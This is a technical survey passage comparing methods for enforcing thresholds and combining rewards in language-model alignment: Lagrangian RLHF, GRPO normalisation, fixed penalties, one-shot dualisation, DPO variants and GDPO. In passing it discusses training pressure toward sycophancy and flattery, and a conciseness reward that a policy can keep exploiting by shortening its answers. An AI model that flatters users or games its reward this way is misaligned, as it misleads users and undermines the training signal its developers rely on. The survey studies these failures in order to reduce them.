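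In practice the policy takes only a few steps between updates to λ, and this delay also encourages swings. Li and colleagues, who stated the constrained problem with a weighted sum of main rewards, show why with a simple game. In its smallest version, one player changes x to raise the product xy while the other changes y to lower it. If both take steps of size α at the same time, each round multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²). With α = 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 rounds.

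The KL penalty slows this spiral by restraining the policy, but λ enters the Lagrangian linearly, so nothing similar restrains the multiplier. Moskovitz and colleagues saw similar swings in the weights when their method set upper limits on both rewards.

### Optimistic updates

Li and colleagues' remedy is to update each side using a prediction of the other's next move. For the multiplier, the prediction comes from the last two gradients. Where the ordinary rule uses the current gradient g_t, the optimistic rule uses

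$$g_t+(g_t-g_{t-1})=2g_t-g_{t-1}$$

Suppose the flattery rate's excess over its limit has fallen from 0.18 to 0.10. The ordinary step is proportional to 0.10 and the optimistic step to 0.02, so with the optimistic step λ almost stops rising before the rate reaches the limit. If the excess is growing, the optimistic step is larger than the ordinary one.

Li and colleagues prove that, with such corrections on both sides, the last policy itself converges to the solution at a geometric rate. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy meets every threshold with a margin, and that the policy can be any distribution. For a policy with a fixed set of parameters, they prove convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the errors in each policy update.

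They first tested the method on a problem with two possible responses. One earned a reward of 1 and the other 0, and the policy could give the rewarded response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gave it exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy was the reference itself. With β at 0.05, the ordinary updates oscillated around this policy, while the optimistic ones converged to it.

The larger test used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round, and took large steps to make the ordinary method unstable. The policy's learning rate was about five times Safe RLHF's, and the step size for λ was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04. The optimistic run ended within its safety limit with a competitive reward, while the ordinary run became less safe. The optimistic policy also had higher average scores for both helpfulness and safety in evaluation.

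The main results are plots, with no numerical estimate of the gain. The same models that supplied the training scores also judged the outcome, so the test shows better control of those scores, not necessarily safer answers. A developer could also have avoided some of the instability by taking smaller steps. The advantage of the optimistic rule is that it adds almost no overhead, since it only requires storing the previous gradient of λ.

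### Normalising the sum distorts the multipliers in GRPO

GRPO normalises rewards within each group of responses to a prompt by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation interferes with the multipliers.

The obvious way to add constraints to GRPO is to combine the scores as S = λ_r r − Σλ_k c_k and normalise the total. Write z for a score normalised on its own, so that it has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within the group. The advantage is then

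$$A=\lambda_r\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_S}\,z_r-\sum_k\lambda_k\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\,z_k$$

where each σ is a standard deviation within the group. The weight on a normalised score is no longer λ alone. It also depends on how much that score varies among the responses.

Suppose the main reward has a standard deviation of 1, and one response in a group of 16 breaks a rule and gets a cost of 1 while the others get 0. The cost's standard deviation is then 0.24, so with equal multipliers the main reward has about four times the weight of the cost. If half the responses break the rule, the main reward has twice the weight. Raising one multiplier also changes σ_S, which changes the weight on every other score.

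Girgis and colleagues instead normalise each score before applying the multipliers, so the weights on the normalised scores are exactly the λs. A single violation among 16 responses is 3.9 standard deviations above the mean cost, so it receives a strong correction even when its multiplier is modest.

Girgis and colleagues normalise each score separately, which changes the proportions of raw reward and costs that the multipliers specify. Within one group, normalising the sum would keep those proportions and change only the size of the update. They acknowledge that their method does not preserve the original objective exactly, but they argue that it makes the multipliers' effect more predictable and training more stable.

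A mathematics experiment reversed the usual roles by making short answers the main reward and correctness a constraint, along with formatting and whether the answer was an integer. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on GSM8K's grade-school word problems and also tested PPO with multipliers. Each cell of the table gives the share of correct answers, then the average length in tokens.

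| Model size | GRPO, sum normalised | GRPO, each score normalised | PPO with multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% (247) | 71.2% (293) | 60.4% (347) |
| 3 billion | 75.1% (335) | 80.2% (350) | 64.2% (753) |
| 7 billion | 73.1% (120) | 88.7% (257) | 89.1% (328) |

Changing the normalisation raised correctness by 5 to 16 percentage points. At 7 billion parameters it also more than doubled the length of the answers, so the policy gave up much of its main reward to protect correctness, as it should under a working constraint. PPO was slightly more accurate at that size and gave even longer answers, but it did much worse with the smaller models.

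The paper also describes training a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan driving routes, with 99% compliance required for each of three rules: avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the correct direction. On real test scenes, the overall driving score (maximum 1) was 0.743 with the normalised sum and 0.774 with separate normalisation. On synthetic scenes that required the model to correct its course, the scores were 0.436 and 0.516, though PPO with multipliers reached 0.536.

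When the sum was normalised, the multiplier for staying in the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the policy still missed the target in training. For a long time, it also kept making faster progress along the route. Normalising the terms separately corrected this within about 1,000 steps. But the trained model stayed in the drivable area in only 92.8% of the real test scenes, so a threshold that holds during training may not hold on harder inputs.

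In these experiments, programs calculated the costs by checking whether each rule was broken or kept. Learned scores for attributes such as harmfulness or candour vary continuously and contain errors, which separate normalisation could enlarge. If all the answers in a group are equally candid, their candour scores differ only because of errors, and dividing by the standard deviation can make those errors as large as real differences would be.

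### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* removes the multiplier update and relies on its fixed penalty for exceeding the limit. In the flattery example with β at 0.5, a penalty weight of 0.3 would leave flattery at 27%. Any weight above 0.5 would hold it at exactly 20%, because the penalty for exceeding the limit would then outweigh the gain, and going further below the limit would bring no benefit.

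A developer who doesn't know the critical weight can choose one that is certainly large enough. Let π̂ be the best policy under the penalty, with an excess cost of v, and let π* be the best policy that meets the limit. Leaving out the KL term, π̂ must do at least as well as π* on the penalised objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]-\lambda v\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]\quad\Longrightarrow\quad v\;\le\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]}{\lambda}$$

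If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the excess is at most R_max/λ. With rewards of up to 10, a weight of λ = 100 would keep the excess to at most 0.1. The theorem in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* gives the same bound for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but two average rewards in that range can differ by twice as much, so the weight has to double to guarantee the same limit.

The guarantee applies to the exact optimum of the penalised problem, which PPO may not reach. A very large weight also makes training abrupt, because the full penalty switches on when a noisy estimate of the average crosses the limit and off when it falls back. The researchers chose a moderate weight by trying several, so this method needs tuning too.

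*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also argues that Lagrangian training can guarantee its limit only on average over the run. This criticism is fair for the ordinary updates, but it does not apply to every method with a multiplier, as Li and colleagues' proof for the last policy shows.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* caps the multiplier and proves that the capped problem is equivalent to the constrained one as long as the permitted range includes an optimal multiplier. In the flattery example, the cap would have to be at least 0.5. The paper's algorithm takes several steps on the multiplier for each step on the policy, which brings the method closer to the fixed penalty.

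People compared a model trained by *Certifiable Safe RLHF*'s method with a Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts, some of which were jailbreaks written to get around safety training. With ties counted as half a win, the new model won 59.5% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 54.4% on helpfulness, which correspond to Elo gains of 67 and 31.

These gains can't be credited to the fixed penalty, because the researchers also replaced the cost model. The new one was a classifier fine-tuned on 2,500 prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe, including jailbreaks and harmless answers that contained alarming words. The new data could plausibly account for much of the difference. On 120 unfamiliar jailbreak prompts, the new policy gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF's gave 22, but the classifier that judged the answers had also been used to train the new policy. Training both policies with the same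 cost model would be a fairer test of the penalty.

### Use in production models

Neither Meta's report on Llama 2 nor OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users mentions adjusting a multiplier during training to enforce a threshold. They cover only one model from 2023 and one update from 2025, so they don't show how common the method is in commercial training. The language models in the experiments above had at most 7 billion parameters.

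## Enforcing thresholds without a reinforcement learning loop

A developer can search for λ before training. In the idealised problem, the best policy for a fixed λ is the reference policy tilted by r − λc, so the developer can estimate the best policy's average cost from the reference policy's responses.

### Finding λ before training

Suppose a developer samples K responses to a prompt from the reference policy and scores each for reward and cost. The tilted policy's average cost on that prompt is approximately

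$$\hat c(\lambda)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,c_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_k-\lambda c_k}{\beta}\Big)$$

In the flattery example with β at 0.5, 200 of the 1,000 stored answers would flatter the user and earn 0.5 more reward. At λ = 0, each of them gets 2.7 times the weight of a similar answer without flattery, which puts the estimated flattery rate at 40%. Raising λ to 0.36 lowers the rate to 25%, and raising it to 0.5 lowers the rate to 20%. Testing each value of λ takes one pass through the stored scores, whereas each update in the training loop needs a new policy.

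The average cost never rises as λ increases, because its slope is minus the variance of the cost divided by β. A binary search can therefore find the right λ without the oscillation that affects updates during training.

*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a two-stage method based on this calculation. The first stage finds λ from stored scores, and the second trains the language model once, with r − λc as an ordinary reward. With several constraints, the first stage finds a separate λ for each. The developer can reuse the same scores to try other thresholds or another β.

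In an illustration with 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, λ converged quickly for several thresholds. Huang and colleagues report that the calculation predicted well how much safer their trained models became.

MoCAN and PeCAN both set each threshold as a margin over the reference policy's average score. MoCAN uses existing reward and safety models. PeCAN works from preference data and replaces those models with two language models, one aligned to each set of preferences. A score computed from these language models' probabilities is known only up to a term that depends on the prompt. PeCAN therefore relies on the margin form, because subtracting the reference policy's average cancels that term.

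### Choosing among samples with a calibrated λ

A developer can also skip the training and use r − λc to choose among sampled responses. LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, does this with a frozen model. In the main experiments, the researchers calibrated λ on 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. For each new prompt, the model generated 20 responses, and LARA returned the one with the highest r − λc.

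The table shows how λ changed with the limit on average cost for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Limit | λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | Infeasible | |

The limit of −3 was slack. At −4.5, a small further reduction in cost would have lowered the main objective about 29 times as much as the same reduction at −4. No λ met the limit of −5, possibly because each set had only 20 responses. The average cost can't fall below the average for the safest response in each set, and larger sets might contain safer ones.

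The measured costs were slightly below the limits. One likely reason is that the researchers chose a high λ, the 97.5th percentile of 10,000 estimates from resampled calibration data. The resampling took about two minutes.

This calibration is only approximate for best-of-N sampling, though the paper treats it as exact. The formula describes a sampler that picks each response with probability proportional to its weight. Best-of-N always picks the top-scoring response, so the two agree only if β is small enough for one response to carry nearly all the weight.

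The match is weaker still for decoders that apply the score to each token, because the right probability for the next token depends on every way the response could continue, which is too much to calculate. The token-level versions were more harmless but less helpful than the starting model, as scored by Safe RLHF's public cost and reward models.

Under the same scoring, best-of-20 with the calibrated λ was more helpful than SafeDPO and similarly harmless. SafeDPO is a DPO variant that reorders preference pairs by safety. Safe RLHF did best overall.

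GPT-4o-mini gave best-of-20 responses similar ratings at λ = 0, the calibrated λ and a larger λ. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o-mini merges helpfulness and harmlessness into a single impression of quality, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models. The calibration may also have made too little difference for a reader to notice, since the average cost fell by only about 0.6 between λ = 0 and the calibrated value.

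### Aligning to one attribute and then the other

Preference data usually record helpfulness and safety separately, while DPO needs pairs ranked by the combined score r − λc. Constrained DPO, which Zixuan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains reward and cost models and uses them to relabel pairs by this score. If one answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and another has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, the first ranks higher when λ is below 0.5 and the second ranks higher when λ is above 0.5.

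Every new λ therefore requires new labels and another DPO run. Huang and colleagues object to this repeated work and point out that the method's update allows λ to become negative.

Stepwise alignment avoids the relabelling by splitting the tilt into two parts. If π_r is the policy that ordinary alignment to the reward would produce, then

$$\pi_\lambda\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_r\,e^{-\lambda c/\beta}$$

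The developer can therefore run DPO on the helpfulness pairs, then run it again on the safety pairs with π_r as the reference and β/λ as the KL coefficient. SACPO, which Wachi and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses this relationship. Its released model was trained with β/λ = 0.025, so λ = 4 if β is 0.1. SACPO has no procedure for finding λ, so the developer has to choose it.

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* also starts by training π_r on the helpfulness pairs. It then solves the tilt equation for the cost and substitutes the result into the Bradley-Terry formula for the safety pairs. With y_s as the safer answer and y_u as the more harmful one, the loss for a pair simplifies to

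$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_s\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_s\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_u\mid x)}{\pi_r(y_u\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

The published version includes the original reference policy in every term, but it cancels out, leaving the DPO loss for SACPO's safety step. The paper reports better results than SACPO. Since one of its models uses λ = 4 and β = 0.1, the same ratio as SACPO's released model, the improvement probably comes from the starting point, data or training settings rather than the objective.

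Unlike SACPO, the full algorithm updates λ. Each round trains a policy, has people label whether samples of its answers are safe, and adjusts λ for the next round. The proof covers a policy chosen at random from all the rounds, not the last one. Because human labels are expensive, the experiments tested two simpler versions. One fixes λ at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The other starts from the model trained at λ = 2 and updates λ for 20 steps, using a cost model to score the current policy's answers. This adaptive version took less than an hour, but it reintroduced the cost model and repeated sampling.

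The paper gives these scores on Safe RLHF's test prompts, where harmlessness is the negative of the cost.

| Version | Limit on cost | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, λ = 3 | None | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| Adaptive | 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| Adaptive | 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| Adaptive | 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| Adaptive | 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Every adaptive run was less harmless than the fixed one, and only the run with the loosest limit was more helpful. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that the adaptive version clearly beats P-SACPO, a variant of SACPO that performed about as well as the fixed-λ models. The adaptive version was also very sensitive to the limit. Changing the limit from 1.495 to 1.5 raised helpfulness by almost 6 points, so the scores are weak evidence that a developer can get a predictable policy by choosing a limit.

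### The smallest correction that stops sycophancy rising

Shapira and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a single attribute, agreement with a user's false claim. Among policies that agree no more often than the reference policy does, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from the ordinary RLHF result. The penalised objective equals a constant minus β times that divergence, so this policy also has the highest penalised reward that the constraint allows.

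Their Theorem 6 shows that this policy is unique and that subtracting a penalty λ* from the reward of every agreeing answer produces it. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's agreeing answers to prompt x, and m₀ the average over its other answers. With β as the KL coefficient (Shapira and colleagues use its inverse), the penalty is

$$\lambda^*(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

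To see why, suppose the reference policy agrees at a rate p, strictly between 0 and 1. A penalty λ multiplies the weight of each agreeing answer by exp(−λ/β), which gives an agreement rate of

$$\frac{p\,m_1e^{-\lambda/\beta}}{p\,m_1e^{-\lambda/\beta}+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

This equals p exactly when m₁exp(−λ/β) = m₀. If the reward would not increase agreement, the penalty is zero and the ordinary RLHF policy is unchanged.

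A penalty may be needed even when agreeing and correcting answers have the same average reward. In the earlier example, where answers with the attribute scored +1 or −1 and all others scored 0, the formula gives a penalty of 0.66, which brings the attribute's rate back from 48% to 20%.

The correction doesn't change the relative odds among answers that agree with the user, or among answers that correct the user. The policy therefore keeps whatever else the reward taught it within each group, including any preference for clear writing or for padding. It also keeps any sycophancy the reference policy already had, as happens with any threshold set at that policy's level.

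Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not generalise to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement at its original level on average across prompts containing false claims. Agreement can then rise on some of those prompts if it falls on others.

Either version needs a detector for agreement during training and a way to tell when the user's claim is false, because a penalty applied to every prompt would also discourage the policy from agreeing with users who are right. For the detector, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model judge, a small trained classifier or a linear probe (a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations). They warn that a detector may fail to distinguish neutrality from mild endorsement.

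Shapira and colleagues describe their correction as theoretical, and none of their experiments trains a policy with the corrected reward. Their tests of reward models and best-of-N sampling concern only the drift, as does a comparison in which a PPO-trained model was more sycophantic than the fine-tuned model it started from.

Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The result supports penalising agreement, but not the claim that this particular penalty preserves more of RLHF's benefits than a cruder one would, a comparison they leave to future work.

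### What the methods cost

The methods differ in how much training and which additional models they need. The reported scores in the last column come from different cost models and prompts, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Data | Models besides the final policy | Weights change? | Reported reward and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot dualisation | Scored reference responses, or preference pairs | Reward and cost models, or two aligned language models | Yes, one final run | PeCAN scored below primal-dual DPO in the latter's tests |
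| Constrained DPO | Pairs relabelled for each λ | Reward and cost models | Yes, one run per λ | Not included in those tests |
| SACPO | Helpfulness pairs and safety pairs | Reward-aligned language model | Yes, two runs | Scored below primal-dual DPO in the latter's tests |
| Primal-dual DPO, λ = 3 | Helpfulness pairs and safety pairs | Reward-aligned language model | Yes, two runs | Reward 0.14, cost −10.60 |
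| LARA, best of 20 | Preference pairs, plus 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each | Reward and cost models, needed for every request | No | Cost −4.13 with a limit of −4 |
| Minimal sycophancy correction | Prompts with false claims | Reward model and agreement detector | Yes | Not tested |

Removing the reinforcement learning loop can greatly reduce the hardware needed for training. The fixed-λ version of primal-dual DPO was trained on one 96-gigabyte GPU, while Safe RLHF used eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. LARA needs no policy training, but it must generate and score 20 responses for every one it returns.

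Safe RLHF's final model still did better than primal-dual DPO on Safe RLHF's own test prompts, according to the reward and cost models and to GPT-4. Primal-dual DPO did better on TruthfulQA's questions, though the same reward and cost models scored those answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, not truthfulness. The team that developed primal-dual DPO ran or downloaded the competing systems itself, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

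### When the calculation doesn't match the trained policy

A λ calculated in advance is correct for the exact tilted policy, but a trained network's average cost can differ from the prediction because the network shares parameters across prompts and training may stop before the optimum. Safe RLHF can respond to this difference because it keeps measuring the policy during training. A one-shot method requires checking the finished policy and retraining if it misses the threshold.

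CAID, a 2025 method by Botong Zhang and colleagues, extends one-shot dualisation to several rounds. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* explains that CAID's analysis focuses on the gap between an ideal policy and one with a fixed set of parameters. Its guarantee assumes that this gap is bounded.

The estimate of λ can also be wrong because the stored responses miss rare behaviour. Suppose a harmful attribute rises, as in the earlier case, from one reference answer in 1,000 to 13% of the ideal policy's answers. With 20 stored responses per prompt, only 2% of prompts have such an answer. Reweighting can't add the missing answers, so the estimated rate would be about 1.8% instead of 13%.

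With a limit of 5%, the developer would conclude that the constraint was slack, set λ to zero, and train a policy that exceeded the limit by 8 percentage points. Even with 128 responses per prompt, the estimate would be only about 6.6%. Best-of-20 has less of this problem because the deployed system also chooses from only 20 responses. For the same reason, LARA recommends sampling at least as many responses in deployment as in calibration.

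*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* proves that its estimate of λ becomes accurate as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the guarantee is very loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, λ is at most 1, and β is 0.5, it takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ responses per prompt to bring the error term for the number of responses below 0.1. The experiments are better evidence that 20 responses per prompt can be enough for best-of-20.

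DPO-based methods have a related weakness. Their losses use only the answers in the preference pairs, so the policy's behaviour on other kinds of answer depends on how the network generalises. The error bound for primal-dual DPO grows when the pairs poorly cover the answers that the trained and optimal policies would give, and it also grows with the number of possible prompts and responses. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token responses, so the bound helps show what the method depends on but isn't useful for predicting a chatbot's error.

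More data of the same kind helps only modestly. Training the reward-aligned model on 1% of about 27,000 helpfulness pairs lowered the final policy's helpfulness from 0.14 to −0.69 and raised its harmlessness from 10.60 to 12.12. The test did not vary the kinds of answer in the pairs.

The same paper proposes collecting new preferences during training to fill gaps in coverage. The algorithm adds a bonus that encourages the policy to give answers unlike those in the existing data, and people then compare these answers. In theory, the guarantee no longer depends on how well the original pairs covered the possible answers. The experiments tested only the fixed-λ and adaptive versions, neither of which uses the bonus.

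## Combining several rewards without thresholds

Developers often train on several rewards without setting a limit on any of them. The simplest way is a fixed-weight sum, in which the score of each response is

$$s(x,y)=\sum_j w_j\,r_j(x,y)$$

and the weights w_j stay constant during training.

### The Pareto front

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other available policy raises one average reward without lowering another. The Pareto front is the set of all such policies. If every weight is positive and there is no KL penalty, the policy with the highest weighted sum is on the front, because a policy that did better on one reward and no worse on the others would have a higher sum.

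A policy on the Pareto front can still have lost a protected attribute completely. Suppose 20% of the reference policy's answers contain candid criticism, including criticism lowers an answer's main reward by 0.5, and the answers are otherwise as good as the model can make them. More criticism then always means less main reward, so the front contains a policy for every frequency of criticism, from none of the answers to all of them.

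Weights are also a clumsy way to choose among these policies. Without a KL penalty, candour disappears entirely when its weight is below 0.5 and appears in every answer when its weight is above 0.5. A KL penalty makes the change gradual but still steep. With β at 0.1, the odds of candour are 0.25·exp((w − 0.5)/0.1), where w is the weight on candour.

| Weight on candour | Answers with candid criticism |
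|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% |
| 0.4 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.7 | 65% |

A developer who doesn't know the 0.5 in advance has to train at several weights and compare the results.

### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed a way to explore the Pareto front with less computation. They train one model on each reward, all from the same starting model, and then average the models' parameters in different proportions. The developer can compare many mixtures by generating and scoring answers from each, with no further training.

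The method relies on the hypothesis that a mixture scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the separate models' scores, taken with the same weights. Rame and colleagues proved that this approximately holds in a simplified setting where the models' parameters stay close together, and then tested it on real models.

In one test, LLaMA-7B was trained to summarise text, with one reward for completeness and another for factuality. The fronts were compared by a measure of area, where lower is better. On news articles, the mixtures scored 0.367 and separate fixed-weight runs scored 0.340. On Reddit posts, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. The mixtures came from two training runs, and their front was about as good as the one from many runs.

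A developer could use these mixtures to protect an attribute by discarding every mixture that scores below the attribute's threshold and keeping the remaining one with the highest main reward. This would apply the threshold after training instead of during it, and would work only if at least one mixture met the threshold.

### Normalising each reward separately

GRPO distorts fixed weights in the same way that it distorts Lagrange multipliers, by giving more influence to whichever reward varies most within a group of answers. *MO-GRPO* (2025) corrects this by rescaling each reward by its variance.

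In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) found that normalising the total reward also discards information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and two programs each score every answer 0 or 1. If the first answer fails both checks, the answers get advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether the second passes one check or both.

Like Girgis and colleagues' method, GDPO normalises each reward separately. It then rescales the combined advantages across the whole batch so that extra rewards don't make the updates larger. Before this rescaling, passing one check gives an advantage of 0.71 and passing both gives 1.41. If two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every answer in a group, one falls by as much as the other rises, so their normalised values cancel. Liu and colleagues give such a group as a case where GDPO produces a signal, but their formula gives every answer in it an advantage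 of zero.

GDPO was tested on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy on the AIME competition problems, followed by the share of answers over the length limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
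| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models. But all three were less accurate on AIME than before training, even though accuracy was one of the two rewards. Their accuracy rose on some of the other mathematics tests.

Lowering the weight on length did little to correct this. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers from the 7-billion-parameter model by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a cut to 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute the weak effect to a difference in difficulty, since a model can learn to write short answers much sooner than to solve harder problems.

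Changing the reward so that only correct answers could earn the length reward worked better. With this change, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its starting level, with 12.3% of answers over the limit. Like Llama 2's switch, this rule applies a condition to each response. It stops a policy from gaining reward through short wrong answers, but it does not guarantee a particular level of accuracy.

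Researchers have used GDPO elsewhere, for instance to train a search agent in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026). But dividing by a standard deviation can distort training when the developer has used the rewards' scales to express priorities, according to *Plan-R1* (2025), which trains a model to plan driving routes.

### Combining gradients

Some methods calculate a separate gradient for each reward and then combine the gradients. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) sets the weights to make the weighted average of the gradients as short as possible. If that average isn't zero, a small enough step in its direction improves every reward. MGDA requires a backward pass for each reward, and the weights can be very uneven. With two perpendicular gradients of lengths 1 and 3, it puts 90% of the weight on the shorter one.

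The guarantee also covers only one small step with exact gradients, whereas training takes hundreds of steps with noisy ones.

### Nine algorithms on the same problems

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) compares nine ways to combine rewards. Five combine the scores: a sum with equal weights, a sum with weights that change during training, a Lagrangian method, a smooth Tchebycheff method (which gives more weight to scores far below their best value so far), and PAMA. The other four combine gradients: MGDA, GradNorm, Nash-MTL and FAMO.

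The main test used MATH-500 problems and three rewards of 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a boxed answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list. Conciseness required a response shorter than the average length of all responses generated so far in training. Because that average falls as responses get shorter, a policy can keep earning this reward by shortening them further.

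Lu and Jiang say a run shows interference if one score falls from its peak by more than the noise and more than 15% of its range, while another score improves. Accuracy fell this way in 19 of 30 runs, which covered three models, the nine algorithms and a new method of their own.

The results depended heavily on the model. Eighteen of the 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. On the base version, accuracy fell from its peak under every existing algorithm except PAMA, which never learned the task. With the same training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the equal-weight sum showed interference. PAMA again failed to learn the task, and the remaining algorithms improved all three scores.

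Training on accuracy alone shows how much of the fall came from combining the rewards. The table gives averages over three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base.

| Rewards | Final accuracy | Fall from peak | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.059 | 505 |
| All three, equal weights | 0.359 | 0.141 | 113 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.153 | 2 |

The base model started at 0.020, so even the run with all three rewards made it much more accurate. Some scores ended below their starting level, which is more worrying. The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model started at 0.48 on MATH-500 and ended between 0.38 and 0.46 under every method except PAMA. Of the larger models, Ministral-8B also fell, from 0.74 to 0.51, as its answers shrank to about 100 tokens, while Qwen3-8B rose from 0.31 to 0.80.

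Lu and Jiang offer a mathematical explanation for the difference between the models. Under certain assumptions, training on a combined score is less likely to stall at a poor solution if the model already gives the best answer a high probability and its token-level gradients reinforce one another. Checking these conditions for a modern language model takes too much computation, so they haven't confirmed that this is why the Qwen3 models did better.

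### Covariance with a summed score

The covariance rule for a single reward also applies to a sum. For a small update of size η, Lu and Jiang show that the average of reward m changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)\Big]=\eta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[w_m\mathrm{Var}(r_m)+\sum_{j\ne m}w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,r_j)\Big]$$

The first term on the right is the reward's own contribution, and the second is the effect of the other rewards. In the candour example, a 20% rate has a variance of 0.16, and candour's covariance with the main reward is −0.08. With a weight w on candour, the total is 0.16w − 0.08, which is positive only if w is above 0.5. In real training the covariances change with the policy, so a weight that protects an attribute at first may be too small later.

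The rule predicted one decline in the experiments. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit instructions, the helpfulness score had a negative covariance with the sum on 42% of prompts, far more than the other two scores, and it ended slightly below its starting level. (Helpfulness here was only a count of words, up to 150.)

But the rule did not predict the main result. Accuracy on MATH-500 had a negative covariance on less than 1% of prompts, yet it fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang point out that the rule describes only one update. Entanglement could also contribute, if shortening the answers to one problem shortens the answers to others.

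Conflicting gradients don't seem to explain the fall either. The gradients of the three rewards rarely pointed in opposing directions on any of the three models tested, which may be why the methods designed to resolve such conflicts did not prevent interference. MGDA had the largest fall, losing 0.42 from its peak accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base.

### What the Lagrangian method constrained

The Lagrangian method was among those that showed interference on both Qwen2.5 models. On MATH-500, its main reward was accuracy, which had no threshold, and it required average scores of at least 0.9 for conciseness and for clarity. The fall in accuracy therefore resulted from enforcing constraints on other attributes, not from a constraint failing to protect accuracy. Lu and Jiang did not report a run with a minimum accuracy, which would be needed to test whether a threshold would have protected it.

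The conciseness threshold was also unusually demanding. Once a policy's answers stop getting shorter, the running average approaches their typical length, and fewer than 90% of the answers are likely to be shorter than that average. To keep meeting the limit, the policy would have to keep shortening its answers. On the base model, the Lagrangian run ended with an accuracy of about 0.44, among the highest of the nine, and its answers were three to four times as long as those from Lu and Jiang's own method.

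IFEval is a clearer test of the constraints themselves. The main reward was the share of instructions followed, with minimums of 0.70 for helpfulness and 0.85 for conciseness.

| Method | Instructions followed | Helpfulness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | 0.693 | 0.715 | 0.904 |
| Lagrangian | 0.755 | 0.736 | 0.582 |
| MGDA | 0.541 | 1.000 | 0.959 |
| Smooth Tchebycheff | 0.241 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

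The Lagrangian method followed the most instructions but missed the conciseness limit it was given by a wide margin. The equal-weight sum met both limits without being given them, so the limits were probably achievable. This inference is weaker because each method's conciseness was scored against its own earlier answers.

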